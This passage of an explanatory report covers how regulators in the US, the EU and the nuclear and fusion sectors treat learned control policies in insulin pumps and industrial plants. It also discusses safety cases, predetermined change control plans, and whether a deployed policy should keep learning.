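A safety case can also be badly wrong. A British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft and its 14 crew in 2006 found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Reviewers should therefore look for ways each claim could be false, and the manufacturer should keep checking the assumptions after sale. If the manufacturer finds in the logs that a unit of insulin lowered someone's glucose by more than the stated amount, the second claim is no longer supported, even if nobody was hurt.

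### What FDA asks of closed-loop devices

The current FDA guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices dates from 29 September 2023. Manufacturers may follow its recommendations or use another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, and FDA asks manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan of a learned controller with the agency. The application should describe the model, its training and how the manufacturer divided the data between training and testing. It should also explain why the patients in the data represent the intended users.

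Most of the guidance applies to any closed-loop controller, but parts of it are harder to satisfy with a learned one. The FDA asks for tests under foreseeable worst-case conditions, across the range of settings and patients. An engineer can often work out how a PID controller will behave between two tested conditions, but a neural network may behave quite differently there than it did in either test.

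FDA also expects the patient model used for testing to generally differ from the one used for design, and asks for validation against independent data. RL4F, the fusion benchmark, trained and tested policies on the same learned model, which would not meet that expectation. For controllers based on clinical rules, manufacturers should consider what changes if the device adjusts treatment more often than clinicians did in the study behind the rule. The same question applies to a policy trained on four-hour windows of hospital records.

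A closed-loop device can also hide a patient's deterioration. If a patient is bleeding and the device keeps blood pressure steady by increasing the vasopressor dose, the blood pressure alarm may never sound. FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past doses and warn the user as it approaches its limits. If the instructions rely on the user to recognise danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that users can do so. A high rate of approved recommendations, as in the iNCDSS trial, wouldn't show that users can recognise danger and step in.

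FDA's guidance refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10 (Edition 1.2, July 2020), the international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, for the development process. Under the standard, the manufacturer must specify how the device responds to a change of target, including its response time, overshoot and remaining error after it settles. The manufacturer must also analyse disturbances, define a fallback mode, record the controller's variables, and address usability and alarms. The manufacturer still has to justify the glucose limit that the device enforces.

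### The rule for automated insulin controllers

Software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump has its own binding rule, 21 CFR 862.1356. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts this software in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The rule resulted from Tandem Diabetes Care's application for its Control-IQ algorithm, which FDA granted on 13 December 2019. FDA published the rule on 14 March 2022.

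The manufacturer must provide clinical data that represent the intended users, and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. It must show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and that the controller keeps operating safely when it receives data outside the specified range. It must also provide a *traceability analysis* that links every hazard to a control it has validated in the final design. This analysis is the part of the rule closest to a safety case. FDA can also require data collection after sale to look for rare harms.

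Unless FDA accepts an alternative, the rule requires the controller to use types of glucose sensor and pump that FDA has cleared for this purpose. This supports the sketch's assumptions about sensor error and delivery. The label must report how often severe low glucose and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study, but the rule sets no maximum rate for either. Many of its requirements use the standard "appropriate, as determined by FDA".

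A later device of the same type can use the 510(k) route if the manufacturer shows that the device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market. The rule doesn't mention machine learning. FDA would have to decide whether a reinforcement-learned policy raises different safety questions from the earlier algorithms. If it does, the manufacturer would need a new classification or the more demanding premarket approval.

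### Is a reinforcement-learned policy already in use?

No approved device is publicly known to use a reinforcement-learned policy in a closed loop. The trials and reviews of learned dosing don't identify one. FDA's classification record for automated insulin controllers describes software that adjusts the infusion according to glucose readings, but it doesn't name a method for designing that software.

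Recent clearances under the rule don't reveal one either. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm on 3 December 2025 (FDA, 2025) and Medtronic's predictive low-glucose algorithm on 3 February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). A third-party database that reproduces the Omnipod letter lists "N/A" for machine learning, which could mean that the algorithm uses none or that the database has no information.

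This limited check can't rule out such a device, because a manufacturer could train a policy by reinforcement learning, freeze it and describe it publicly as an algorithm. A fuller search would cover every clearance under the rule, FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and approvals in other countries, but only the manufacturer could settle some cases.

### Changing a model after approval

A significant change to a device normally needs a new marketing application. A *predetermined change control plan* lets FDA approve certain changes in advance, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is from August.

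Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The company might plan to retrain the insulin policy once a year on data from new users. It would commit in advance to a test on patients whose data it had never used for training, set the results a new version must achieve, and leave the filter unchanged. It would also explain how to return users to the old version if the new one did worse.

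Such a plan wouldn't cover extending the device to children, because that would change the intended users. It also wouldn't cover replacing the filter with a learned one, because the safety case depends on the existing filter.

### How the EU's device rules and AI Act combine

In the EU, a learned insulin controller must satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Under the device regulation, closed-loop treatment systems of this kind are in class III, the highest risk class. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess them before sale.

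The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical devices remain on that list after the 2026 reform. The high-risk duties cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The manufacturer can demonstrate compliance with both the AI Act and the medical device law in a single assessment.

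The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. AI in medical devices generally falls under the later date.

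| Learned controller | Position under the AI Act | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller or surgical robot | Medical device under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or heating | Use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Chiller controller that only saves energy | Not high-risk if its failure can't endanger people or property | None |

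IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some medical devices may also fall under Annex III and be subject to the earlier date. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is a likely example.

The third row reflects a narrower definition of "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to Mondaq, a system that merely improves performance is excluded only if its failure creates no health or safety risk. A policy that can overload a power line therefore isn't exempt from the duties just because its purpose is efficiency.

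The medical device industry wanted the reform to remove its products from the AI Act's direct requirements, as it did with machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) complains that devices still face parallel duties. The final law makes a smaller concession by letting the European Commission limit a particular AI Act requirement where device law already gives equivalent protection.

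These rules could change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that might exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on this reform in December 2026.

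Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal would also let manufacturers rely more on computer-based studies and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. The longer deadline deserves scrutiny for learned controllers because thousands of devices may run the same policy, so a fault that harms one patient can harm others before the manufacturer reports it.

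### Industrial and nuclear safety functions

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, also covers how engineers develop software. They write down what the software must do, design code to do it, and trace each requirement to a test. A learned policy fits this process badly, because no line of its code corresponds to a rule such as "open the valve above 10 bar". Ordinary measures of test coverage also lose their value. Almost all of a neural network's code runs on every input, so a few tests can cover the code while leaving most of the behaviour untested.

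The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI for *fault correction* at SIL 2 and above, and a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice. This is narrower than the ban on AI that engineers sometimes cite. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI within a safety function from AI outside a safety function that can still affect it, for example by making the function act more often. A learned reactor-power controller with separate protection would be in the second group.

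US design criteria for fission reactors require the protection system to remain adequate after any single failure in the control system. This requirement could allow a learned controller, but the operator would still have to show that it can't cause an accident worse than those in the plant's safety analysis. If the analysis assumes a maximum speed for withdrawing control rods, the rod drives have to enforce that limit whatever the controller commands.

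A learned component inside the protection system would be much harder to justify, because the operator would need evidence of how often the network itself fails when it is needed. In 2024 the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice on AI, which recommends considering both the consequences of a failure and how much the AI does without a person. The advice doesn't approve or prohibit reinforcement learning.

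### Why fusion machines face different rules

A fusion plasma goes out when control fails, whereas a fission reactor contains a chain reaction that can run out of control and fuel that keeps producing heat after shutdown. The main radiation hazards in a fusion reactor are tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel, and parts of the machine that neutrons have made radioactive.

In April 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore decided to license near-term fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, not its rules for reactors. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024. The UK's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from nuclear site licences, so the workplace safety and environmental regulators oversee them instead. France licenses ITER, the large international tokamak, as a nuclear installation.

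The lighter rules don't reduce the risk that a learned plasma controller will damage the machine. A disruption could damage a coil and stop a power plant for months without releasing radioactive material. A radiation regulator has little reason to prevent that loss, so the owner and insurers may have to demand the strictest evidence. The developer also has good reason to base the radiation safety case on the vessel and a limit on tritium. If the case instead relied on the learned controller to prevent a release, the controller would become part of a safety function and need much stronger evidence.

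### Should a policy keep learning in service?

Regulators can approve planned updates, so the disagreement is over how much a learned policy may change without another review. Like FDA's change control plans, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act lets a system that continues to learn change without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

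The case for freezing the policy is that all the evidence then applies to the controller in use. In the insulin example, 3,600 users would accumulate the required 300 user-years in a month. If the company updated the policy every month, it would replace each version just as it had gathered enough evidence for that version. If the device learned separately for each user, one person would have to use an unchanged policy for 300 years to provide the same evidence. A device that learns by trial and error also gives some doses partly to test their effects, which makes treatment an experiment.

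A frozen policy can become less safe, however, because patients age, their sensitivity to insulin changes, and manufacturers replace sensors. Delaying the correction of a known fault also harms people. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes pre-authorised changes as potentially useful for AI devices designed to evolve. Omnipod 5, which is already on the market, adapts in a limited way by adjusting its estimate of a user's daily insulin needs from recent use. This changes a few quantities within a fixed algorithm, which is much easier to check than a change to a whole network.

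Supporters of continued learning can also argue that the evidence should be about the learning procedure, not each policy it produces. If many users' devices learned separately and went 300 user-years without a severe episode, the company could claim that the procedure has a low average rate of severe episodes. But learning could still have gone badly for a few users, and policies in their third year might behave differently from those in the trial.

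A fixed safety filter offers a stronger argument because its proof holds whatever the policy learns. But the filter would have to support the safety claim alone, and an insulin filter can't, because it depends on a sensor that can fail and a patient whose response can change. A learning policy might also start to trigger the filter more often, which would undermine the first claim in the safety case.

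For drug dosing, the evidence currently favours keeping the policy fixed between tested updates and limiting any adaptation to the individual patient to a few bounded quantities. The manufacturer can run a new version alongside the old one without giving the doses the new one recommends, then release it to a small group before wider use. Daily retraining is much easier to defend for a chiller, where a day of poor control wastes some energy or reduces comfort.

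Under the AI Act's transition rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly. A manufacturer could therefore postpone a worthwhile improvement to avoid the duties, so regulators should ask why a controller's policy has not changed, as well as why it has.
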